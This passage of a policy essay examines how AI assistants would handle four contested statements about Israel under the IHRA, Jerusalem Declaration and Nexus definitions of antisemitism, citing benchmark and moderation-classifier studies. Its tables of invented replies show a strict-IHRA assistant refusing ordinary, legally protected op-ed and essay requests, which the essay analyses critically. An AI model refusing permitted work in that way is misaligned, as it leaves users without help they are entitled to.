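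Opponents of the IHRA definition have mostly argued about its use at universities. The civil liberties group FIRE (2024) told Texas officials that the definition is unsuitable for deciding which speech a public institution may punish. FIRE accepts that universities must act against threats, incitement and serious harassment, including when these are antisemitic. FIRE's legal argument does not apply to AI companies, which are private and have free speech rights of their own, but its practical argument does, because an assistant that refused to help with any statement matching an IHRA example would turn away users whose opinions the law protects.

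Rutgers Law School's *Threats to Free Speech and Palestinian Civil Rights* (2025) objects on different grounds, arguing that the IHRA definition treats people who expose the subordination of Palestinians as antisemites and so enforces a "political orthodoxy". At an AI company, this would mean that a Palestinian user who asks for help with an essay on her family's expulsion gets a warning about antisemitism instead of a draft. A supporter of the definition can answer that the IHRA text protects such an essay and that the company would have misapplied it. That is a sound reading of the text, but Soemer and colleagues' annotators flagged phrases such as "Apartheid-Israel" in some tweets, which suggests that trained readers may come closer to flagging such an essay than the wording requires.

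Companies may respond to this pressure even though no law requires them to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and a low score in a public ranking can damage a company's reputation.

### The ADL AI Index

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published such a ranking in January 2026. Its AI Index scored six models out of 100, based on more than 25,000 chats. Claude scored highest at 80, followed by ChatGPT (57), DeepSeek (50), Gemini (49), Llama (31) and Grok (21). The ADL sorted its prompts into three categories, "anti-Jewish", "anti-Zionist" and "extremist".

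The ADL says the index measures how well models "detect and counter antisemitic and extremist tropes and narratives". Detecting a statement and countering it are different tasks. A model should recognize "Jews run the banks" as a myth and refute it, and all three definitions would support that. But "Replace Israel with one democratic state, with equal rights for all between the river and the sea" is a political proposal that the Jerusalem Declaration lists as not antisemitic. If a benchmark counted it as a narrative to counter, a model that set out the arguments on both sides would lose points for doing what OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models.

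The ADL's introduction to the index does not define "anti-Zionist", so readers cannot tell from it whether any of the four test statements belongs in the category. A narrow category would cover old myths with "Zionists" in place of "Jews", much as Meta's rule does. It would exclude all four statements, and few supporters of any definition of antisemitism would object to training towards it. A broad category would cover opposition to a Jewish state. It would almost certainly include "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour" and the call for one democratic state, and it might include the boycott call. "Suspend Israel from international sport for its conduct in Gaza" is the least likely to fall under it, since it takes no position on Zionism.

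There is some reason to expect the broader version, because the ADL supports the IHRA definition and its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, has said that anti-Zionism is antisemitism. But that general position does not show how the ADL's researchers wrote a particular set of prompts. Separating "anti-Zionist" from "anti-Jewish" at least lets a developer see the result for each.

The single overall score hides that difference. Suppose the three categories counted equally, and a model scored 90 on both anti-Jewish and extremist material but 60 on the anti-Zionist prompts, for an overall score of 80. Perfect scores in the first two categories would raise the overall score to just under 87, so the developer could reach 90 only by improving on the anti-Zionist prompts. If those prompts included the four test statements, the easiest way to move up the ranking would be to train the model to argue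 against those statements. The developer would then have adopted the ADL's view of anti-Zionism in practice, even though its published rules still named no definition.

The scores are out of date. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and has since released newer models. Anthropic and Google have also replaced the leading models they offered when the ADL ran its tests. A model's rank in the January 2026 index is therefore weak evidence of how its successor would respond to any of the four statements.

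## The same requests to an AI assistant under each of the three definitions

An AI company that wrote one of the three definitions into its content policy would start from the verdicts in this table. Each cell also gives the clause that decides the verdict, from the IHRA definition, *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (JDA) or the Nexus Project's document.

| Test statement | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus Document |
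|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour" | Flags, subject to context: example on self-determination | Clears: guideline 12, on opposing Zionism | Clears, unless the reason is that Jews alone lack the right: item 7 |
| 2. "Suspend Israel from international sport for its conduct in Gaza", said by someone silent about other states | Leaves open: example on double standards, against the sentence protecting ordinary criticism | Clears: guideline 15, on double standards | Clears, unless the sole reason is that Israel is a Jewish state: item 9 |
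| 3. "Boycott Israeli goods, universities and artists until Israel complies with international law" | Leaves open; many supporters flag: no clause on boycotts | Clears: guideline 14, on boycotts | Clears, unless the sole reason is that Israel is a Jewish state: general rule on nonviolent political action, and item 9 |
| 4. "Replace Israel with one democratic state, with equal rights for all between the river and the sea" | Leaves open; many supporters flag: example on self-determination | Clears: guideline 12, on constitutional arrangements | Clears, unless only Jews lose national rights: item 8 |

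### What users ask an assistant to do

A definition can be used to judge whether a statement is antisemitic, but a developer still has to decide how the assistant should respond. IHRA's own text separates these questions, since it describes antisemitic acts as criminal only "when they are so defined by law". The right response also depends on the task, which may be writing an op-ed that argues for the statement, answering the question "Is this antisemitic?", labeling a post for a moderator, or giving the assistant's own view.

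An op-ed carries the user's name, and readers can respond to it. Assistants often draft arguments for positions their developers don't hold, so a company could reasonably help with an article that its policy flags. It could also refuse one that its policy clears, for example because the draft libels a named person.

Someone who asks whether a statement is antisemitic wants information, so the assistant can explain a disagreement or ask where the statement appeared. A moderator usually needs a yes or no, and whoever wrote the post is not there to explain it.

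When the assistant gives its own opinion, it is the speaker. Much of the context that matters under the JDA and Nexus concerns the speaker's life, such as a Palestinian's experience of the Israeli state. An assistant has no such history and may repeat the same opinion to millions of people, so it has good reason to be more cautious here than with an op-ed.

### "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour"

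A company using the IHRA definition can write a strict policy, which treats any statement matching one of the eleven examples as antisemitic, or a literal one, which follows the definition's wording that such statements "could" be antisemitic, depending on context. The table uses the strict policy, and its responses are invented for illustration.

| Task | Strict IHRA policy | JDA policy | Nexus policy |
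|---|---|---|---|
| Write the op-ed | "I can't argue that Israel's existence is racist. I can help you criticize its laws, its government or what happened in 1948." | "Here is a draft. It opens with the 2018 law that reserves national self-determination for Jews." | "Would you make the same case against other states founded for one people? The article should explain that." |
| "Is this antisemitic?" | "Yes. It denies the Jewish people their right to self-determination." | "Not on the face of it. People can oppose Zionism without hostility to Jews, though some who oppose it are hostile." | "It depends on the reason. It is antisemitic if the speaker would deny this right to Jews alone." |
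| Label a post | "Antisemitic: denial of self-determination." | "No violation in the text. Check the account's earlier posts." | "No violation. The post gives no reason for the claim." |
| Give its own view | "I disagree. The claim denies Jews a right that other peoples have." | "I don't take a side on Israel's founding. I don't consider the claim antisemitic in itself." | "I don't take a side on Israel's founding. I would object to denying this right only to Jews." |

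Under a literal IHRA policy, the assistant would probably draft the op-ed, perhaps after asking what the writer means by "existence". It might answer the question with "This matches an example in the IHRA definition, but context matters. Who said it, and where?" It would send the post to a human moderator. These responses are closer to the Nexus column than to the strict IHRA column.

If the user types only the slogan and asks for an op-ed, drafting it can change how the definitions judge the result. A competent draft adds evidence, and the JDA's guideline 13 protects evidence-based criticism of a state's founding principles. The draft will probably also argue from a general principle about ethnic states, because such principles persuade readers, and Nexus gives opposition to ethnonationalism as a motive that isn't antisemitic. The finished op-ed can therefore pass under both the JDA and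 Nexus, whatever the user privately thinks of Jews.

The JDA and Nexus assistants both decline to take a side on Israel's founding, but each reply includes a judgment about antisemitism that some users will reject.

### "Replace Israel with one democratic state"

The IHRA text does not settle whether statement 4 is antisemitic, so a company that flags it is relying on a common reading of the self-determination example, not just the wording. These responses are also illustrations.

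| Task | Strict IHRA policy | JDA policy | Nexus policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the op-ed | "I can't argue for replacing Israel. I can compare one-state and two-state proposals, or write about equal rights for Palestinians." | "Here is a draft. It argues that everyone living under one government should elect it." | "Here is a draft. I added a paragraph on how the new state would protect Jews' safety and religious rights." |
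| "Is this antisemitic?" | "Yes. It would end the Jewish people's self-determination in their own state." | "Not on the face of it. It proposes full equality for everyone who lives there." | "Not as worded. It would be if the plan denied that Jews are a people and took away their rights on that basis." |
| Label a post | "Antisemitic: denial of self-determination." | "No violation. The post calls for equal rights for all." | "No violation. The post does not single out Jews for fewer rights." |
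| Give its own view | "I don't support a plan that takes self-determination away from Jews." | "I don't take a side between one state and two." | "I don't take a side on the number of states. Any plan should keep Jews and Palestinians safe." |

Under a literal IHRA policy, the assistant could explain that the definition does not settle the question, and that people who think Jewish self-determination requires a Jewish state usually answer yes. The assistant could also ask whether Israelis would vote on the change.

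The extra paragraph in the Nexus draft makes the article fit item 8 better and probably makes it more persuasive. But the user did not ask for it. If he deletes it, the assistant has no good reason to refuse to continue, because leaving out a safeguard is not the same as denying Jews their safety.

If the user then asks for a version in which Jews lose the vote, the assistant would refuse under all three policies. It could reply, "I can't write a plan that gives Jews fewer rights than their neighbors." The JDA's guideline 10 covers this directly, the Nexus core definition includes conditions that keep Jews from taking part in politics as equals, and IHRA's closing sentence on discrimination also supports refusing.

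### The sport and boycott statements

When a user requests an op-ed arguing "Suspend Israel from international sport for its conduct in Gaza", not mentioning other states is even weaker evidence of a double standard than it would be in public, because someone who wants one article about Israel has no reason to mention Sudan. All three policies would allow the op-ed unless the company had added a stricter rule. Under an IHRA policy, the assistant might include football's suspension of Russia, since the comparison helps the op-ed qualify as criticism similar to that made of other countries. If asked to label a post making the same demand, the assistant should send it to a person under an IHRA policy, because the text alone cannot show a double standard. Under the JDA or Nexus, it would find no violation.

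The policies differ more on "Boycott Israeli goods, universities and artists until Israel complies with international law." If a company follows the many IHRA supporters who flag boycott calls, its assistant will refuse to write the op-ed and will label the post antisemitic. Under the other two policies, the assistant will write the op-ed and won't label the post antisemitic. Under any of the three, the assistant could decline to recommend or oppose a boycott in its own voice.

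A campaigner might next ask for a list of performers to exclude. The assistant could reply, "I can list performers who tour with Israeli government funding. I won't sort them by whether they are Jewish." The refusal follows from all three definitions. Offering the list is acceptable under the JDA and Nexus, but a strict IHRA policy would probably rule it out.

### Refusals under a strict IHRA policy

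A strict policy is predictable. Users can read the examples, and two moderators will usually reach the same result on statement 1. It also protects Jewish users by stopping the assistant from producing, in seconds, polished arguments that their people should have no state.

But it rules out arguments that appear regularly in newspapers, university courses and Jewish debate. An assistant could refuse to help a rabbinical student write an essay defending the Pittsburgh Platform's view that Jews are not a nation, on the ground that the essay denies Jewish self-determination. A company could make an exception for historical or educational work, but it would then have to explain why the same argument becomes unacceptable when the student sends it to a newspaper.

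A company using the IHRA definition must also decide whether to keep the word "could". Dropping it gives moderators a usable rule, but no longer the one IHRA adopted. If the word stays, the assistant must collect context, send cases to people or give conditional answers, so a company that wanted a clear rule may not have one.

An anti-Zionist Jewish user could fairly object that a machine is calling her religious convictions antisemitic. A Palestinian could object that the assistant helps him describe how his grandparents lost their home but not argue for the conclusion he draws from it. Some supporters of Israel would welcome the refusals. Others might find them useless for preparing a debate, since a student who has to answer the case against Israel needs to read a strong version of it. Under a literal policy, a supporter could complain instead that the assistant hedges about a statement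 that closely matches one of IHRA's examples.

### Missing context under a JDA policy

When a conversation begins, an AI assistant rarely knows the user's intention, past statements or identity, and all three can matter under the JDA. It can ask about intention, and a long conversation may reveal a pattern. Identity is the most awkward because if the assistant asks whether the user is Palestinian before deciding how to read a request, people will get different treatment according to their ethnicity, or will learn to claim the ethnicity that gets them the response they want.

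In practice, a company would probably ignore identity and rely on the lists. The assistant would then tell many users that contested statements are not antisemitic. The JDA says only that they are not antisemitic "on the face of it", and a short answer can easily omit that qualifier, just as it can omit the "could" in the IHRA definition. A user who hears "No, that isn't antisemitic" may think the assistant has examined the incident, when it has only matched a sentence to a guideline.

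Labeling posts for a moderator is also very close to the "hate speech code" that the JDA advises against, whereas answering a user's question is close to the educational use it welcomes. A company could follow this advice by using the JDA only to explain disputes. It would then have to rely on its general rules on hatred to decide which posts to remove, even though it wanted a definition for that purpose.

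A Jewish user who has found statement 1 painted near her synagogue could object that the assistant judged the words acceptable without considering where they appeared. She would be right, and a careful JDA policy would require the assistant to ask about location first. A Palestinian could object, as Palestine Legal did about the declaration, that the policy still restricts how he describes his own oppression. For example, the assistant might soften a draft in which he called Israel "the ultimate evil", a phrase that guideline 4 treats as possible coded language. Supporters of Israel could complain that the company presents one group of scholars' view as neutral, although many Jewish organizations reject it.

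### Restated motives under a Nexus policy

Under Nexus, two users can ask for the same article and get different responses because they gave different reasons. If a user writes that Jews should not count as a people and the assistant declines, he can start a new conversation and write that he opposes all ethnic states. The assistant cannot know which explanation was true. The policy therefore works best against people who state their prejudices openly, while those who have learned the acceptable wording can still get the article.

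The company could reduce this problem by judging only the reasons users volunteer and not asking about motives. But most people volunteer no reason, so its verdicts on statements 1 to 4 would be nearly the same as under the JDA.

A Jewish user could object that the policy makes it too easy to disguise hostility. A Palestinian could ask why he has to explain himself before getting help with an article arguing against a Jewish state, when a user who wants an article arguing for one does not. A supporter of Israel could object that, because of the word "solely" in item 9, the assistant could hardly ever flag anyone.

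### Whether an assistant can be neutral

Any company that adopts one of the three definitions takes a side. The verdict table shows the sides on statement 1. On statements 2 to 4, someone could use the IHRA text to make a charge of antisemitism that the JDA and Nexus reject.

Adopting none of the definitions does not solve the problem, because the assistant then follows whatever rule it learned in training, and the company does not know exactly what that rule is. Five of the eight open models that Patel and colleagues tested cited IHRA in their own definitions of antisemitism, though a model that quotes IHRA does not necessarily apply it. The models also differed from one another when the prompt contained no definition. Google's two Gemma models found most of the antisemitic tweets but wrongly flagged many others, while Meta's larger Llama model came closest to the human labels. All eight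 flagged a post alleging that weapons made in Israel "are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing", which annotators using IHRA had cleared. Newer models may do better.

Some researchers test neutrality by giving a model matched requests from opposing sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares how much substantive help each side gets and whether the rhetoric and framing are consistent, using pairs such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment in making a model more even-handed, for which researchers generated 3,240 new prompt pairs across nine types of task. They measured even-handedness with Paired Prompts, a method from Anthropic.

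This approach creates a clear imbalance. An assistant with a strict IHRA policy would refuse to write an op-ed supporting statement 4 but could write one supporting permanent Israeli rule without votes for Palestinians, unless the company's general rules against discrimination prohibited it.

Statement 1 is harder to pair with an opposite. One option might be "The existence of a Palestinian state would be a racist endeavour". That pairing assumes the two national claims are alike, but some supporters of Israel argue that abolishing an established state is different from opposing a new one. Another might be "Zionism is a movement for national liberation", which none of the three policies would flag. The choice of pair largely determines whether the assistant looks biased.

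An assistant can treat reasonably matched requests alike and withhold its own opinion, but it cannot give a moderator a neutral yes or no on statement 1, because the moderator will act on either answer.

### Enforcing only what all three texts flag

A company could refuse or remove only speech that all three definitions treat as antisemitic, such as conspiracy myths about Jews, collective blame and plans to expel Jews from Israel. Halevy and colleagues used a similar rule to select incident reports, keeping a report with a disputed label, such as BDS activity, if it also had an agreed one. A platform that applied this rule to posts would leave up "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour" but remove a post that added "and Jews control the banks that pay for it".

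This rule, which requires all three definitions to agree that a statement is antisemitic, is easier to defend in public than any single definition. It also protects Jewish users against the attacks that both camps recognize. But an assistant following it would write op-eds for all four test statements and label none of them antisemitic. Because the rule can never be stricter than the most permissive definition, the JDA's supporters would get nearly everything they want in enforcement.

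Supporters of the IHRA definition could fairly object that the company has presented their defeat as a compromise. The company can answer that it has only declined to punish the statements, not declared them free of antisemitism. That distinction matters to a user who asks whether the statements are antisemitic, but not to one who wants the post removed.

### Reporting the disagreement

When someone asks "Is this antisemitic?", the assistant can give the answer under each definition. For statement 1, it could reply, "The main definitions disagree. Under IHRA it could be antisemitic depending on context, because it closely matches one of the definition's examples. Under the Jerusalem Declaration it is not antisemitic on the face of it. Under Nexus it is antisemitic if the speaker would deny this right to Jews alone. Where did you see it?"

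For statement 4, the answer might be, "The Jerusalem Declaration lists this proposal as not antisemitic, and the proposal as worded is not antisemitic under Nexus either. The IHRA definition doesn't mention it, but many of its supporters say that replacing Israel would deny Jews self-determination."

There is some evidence that people accept answers of this kind. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it about equally and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The researchers tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 controversial issues. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated an AI response on each.

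The balanced responses had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants on the more conservative side of an issue gave them an average approval of 0.68, and those on the more liberal side gave them 0.69. Responses that argued for the participant's own side scored only slightly higher, at 0.74 and 0.75, and responses that argued for the other side scored below 0.5. The balanced response came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues.

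Some groups approved of the balanced response much less than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one on their own side, because they disapproved of including the opposing case at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Many Jews and Palestinians may feel the same way about statement 1. The study grouped people by their position on each issue, so a similar test on Israel could find equal approval from two large groups of Americans even if most Jewish or Palestinian participants disliked the answer.

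An assistant that reports the disagreement also has to choose what to emphasize. Giving each definition one sentence makes all three look equally established, though far more governments have adopted IHRA, but mentioning the number of adoptions makes IHRA look like the official answer. A good response might mention the number only if the user asks which definition an institution is likely to use.

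The method becomes misleading if the assistant applies it to every request. "Zionists control the media and the banks" is antisemitic under all three texts, and an assistant asked whether it is antisemitic should say yes. The method also doesn't help a moderator who has to decide whether a post stays up.

### Letting the deploying organization choose

A university, platform or charity that builds a service on an AI model could choose its own definition. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that classify content under a written policy the organization supplies, and return a verdict with their reasoning. Staff can replace the IHRA text with the JDA by editing the prompt, whereas an ordinary classifier would need retraining.

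They would still have to rewrite either text. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which OpenAI prepared with ROOST, its partner in open safety tools, recommends separate lists of violating and safe content, with examples close to the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. IHRA's "could", the JDA's "on the face of it" and Nexus's "As a general rule" all create the difficulty the guide warns about.

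The guide also recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. A company using IHRA would have to decide whether the sentence protecting ordinary criticism overrides the double-standards example. Early testing by ROOST and OpenAI suggested that policies work best at about 400 to 600 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The IHRA text that Patel and colleagues put in their prompts had 767 tokens, and the JDA is longer. To shorten either one, a company would have to decide which qualifications to cut.

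Models also make mistakes with complicated policies. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested them on 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy:

- The simplest version had about 16 independent rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified exactly which rules the conversation had broken in 54.0% of cases, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so in 38.6%.
- The second version added exceptions and conditions. GPT-5.5 fell to 35.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard to 2.0%.
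- The third version expressed the rules in invented concepts that the models could not have met in training. The scores were 12.9% and 0.2%.

The test is severe because missing one of several rules counts as complete failure, while a moderator may need only one verdict. OpenAI has also released stronger general models since. But the trouble with exceptions matters for all three definitions. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked context that ruled it out. An assistant could make the same mistake by clearing a post claiming that Jews control banks because it also contains ordinary criticism of Israel.

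When gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This suggests asking about each example or guideline in these definitions separately. ROOST and OpenAI also found that putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduces accuracy, so an organization that wants all three verdicts should run the model separately for each definition. Using the same posts each time would also provide a comparison between the definitions, which researchers have not yet published.

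A model may also follow patterns from its training instead of applying the policy it is given. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to prevent this by training a small model on contradictory policies. The same post might break one policy and comply with another, so the model could label posts correctly only by using the policy text. On the team's own hate speech test, the model scored an F1 of 0.91, against 0.87 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the two tied at 0.84 on an outside benchmark.

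This training could suit a dispute in which the definitions judge "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour" differently. But Chakrabarti and colleagues used only policies that people apply very consistently, and they left out criteria that require checking whether a claim is true or inferring what its author intended. "Evidence-based" in the JDA requires the first, and "solely because it is a Jewish state" in Nexus requires the second. An IHRA policy would be easier to fit to this method than either of those, provided its writers replaced the context clause with fixed rules.

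*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) found that changing the definition of hate speech in a prompt affected the performance of three language models, but not in a consistent way. An organization that switches definitions should therefore test the new prompt on its own model, because some of the changed labels may come from how the model handles the wording rather than from what the new definition means.

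An organization that chooses the definition still lacks full control. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the developer's instructions take priority. If the developer's rules classed denial of Israel's right to exist as hateful, a university that supplied the JDA might not get judgments that follow it. Neumann and colleagues argue that people affected by moderation need disclosure and a way to appeal, and that a model should only assist human decisions because it cannot take responsibility for them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) also warns that a model may interpret a policy rigidly and miss the human context.

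Local choice also means a student could get help with an op-ed at one university and be refused at another. This is tolerable if both universities publish their definitions and let students challenge decisions. A Palestinian student at a university that uses IHRA, or a Jewish student at one that uses the JDA, may still feel that the institution has sided against them, but each knows whom to ask for a change. When people use a general chatbot at home, no university or platform makes the choice for them. The AI company is then the deploying organization, and it has to choose a definition, report that the definitions disagree, or leave the answer to the model's training.
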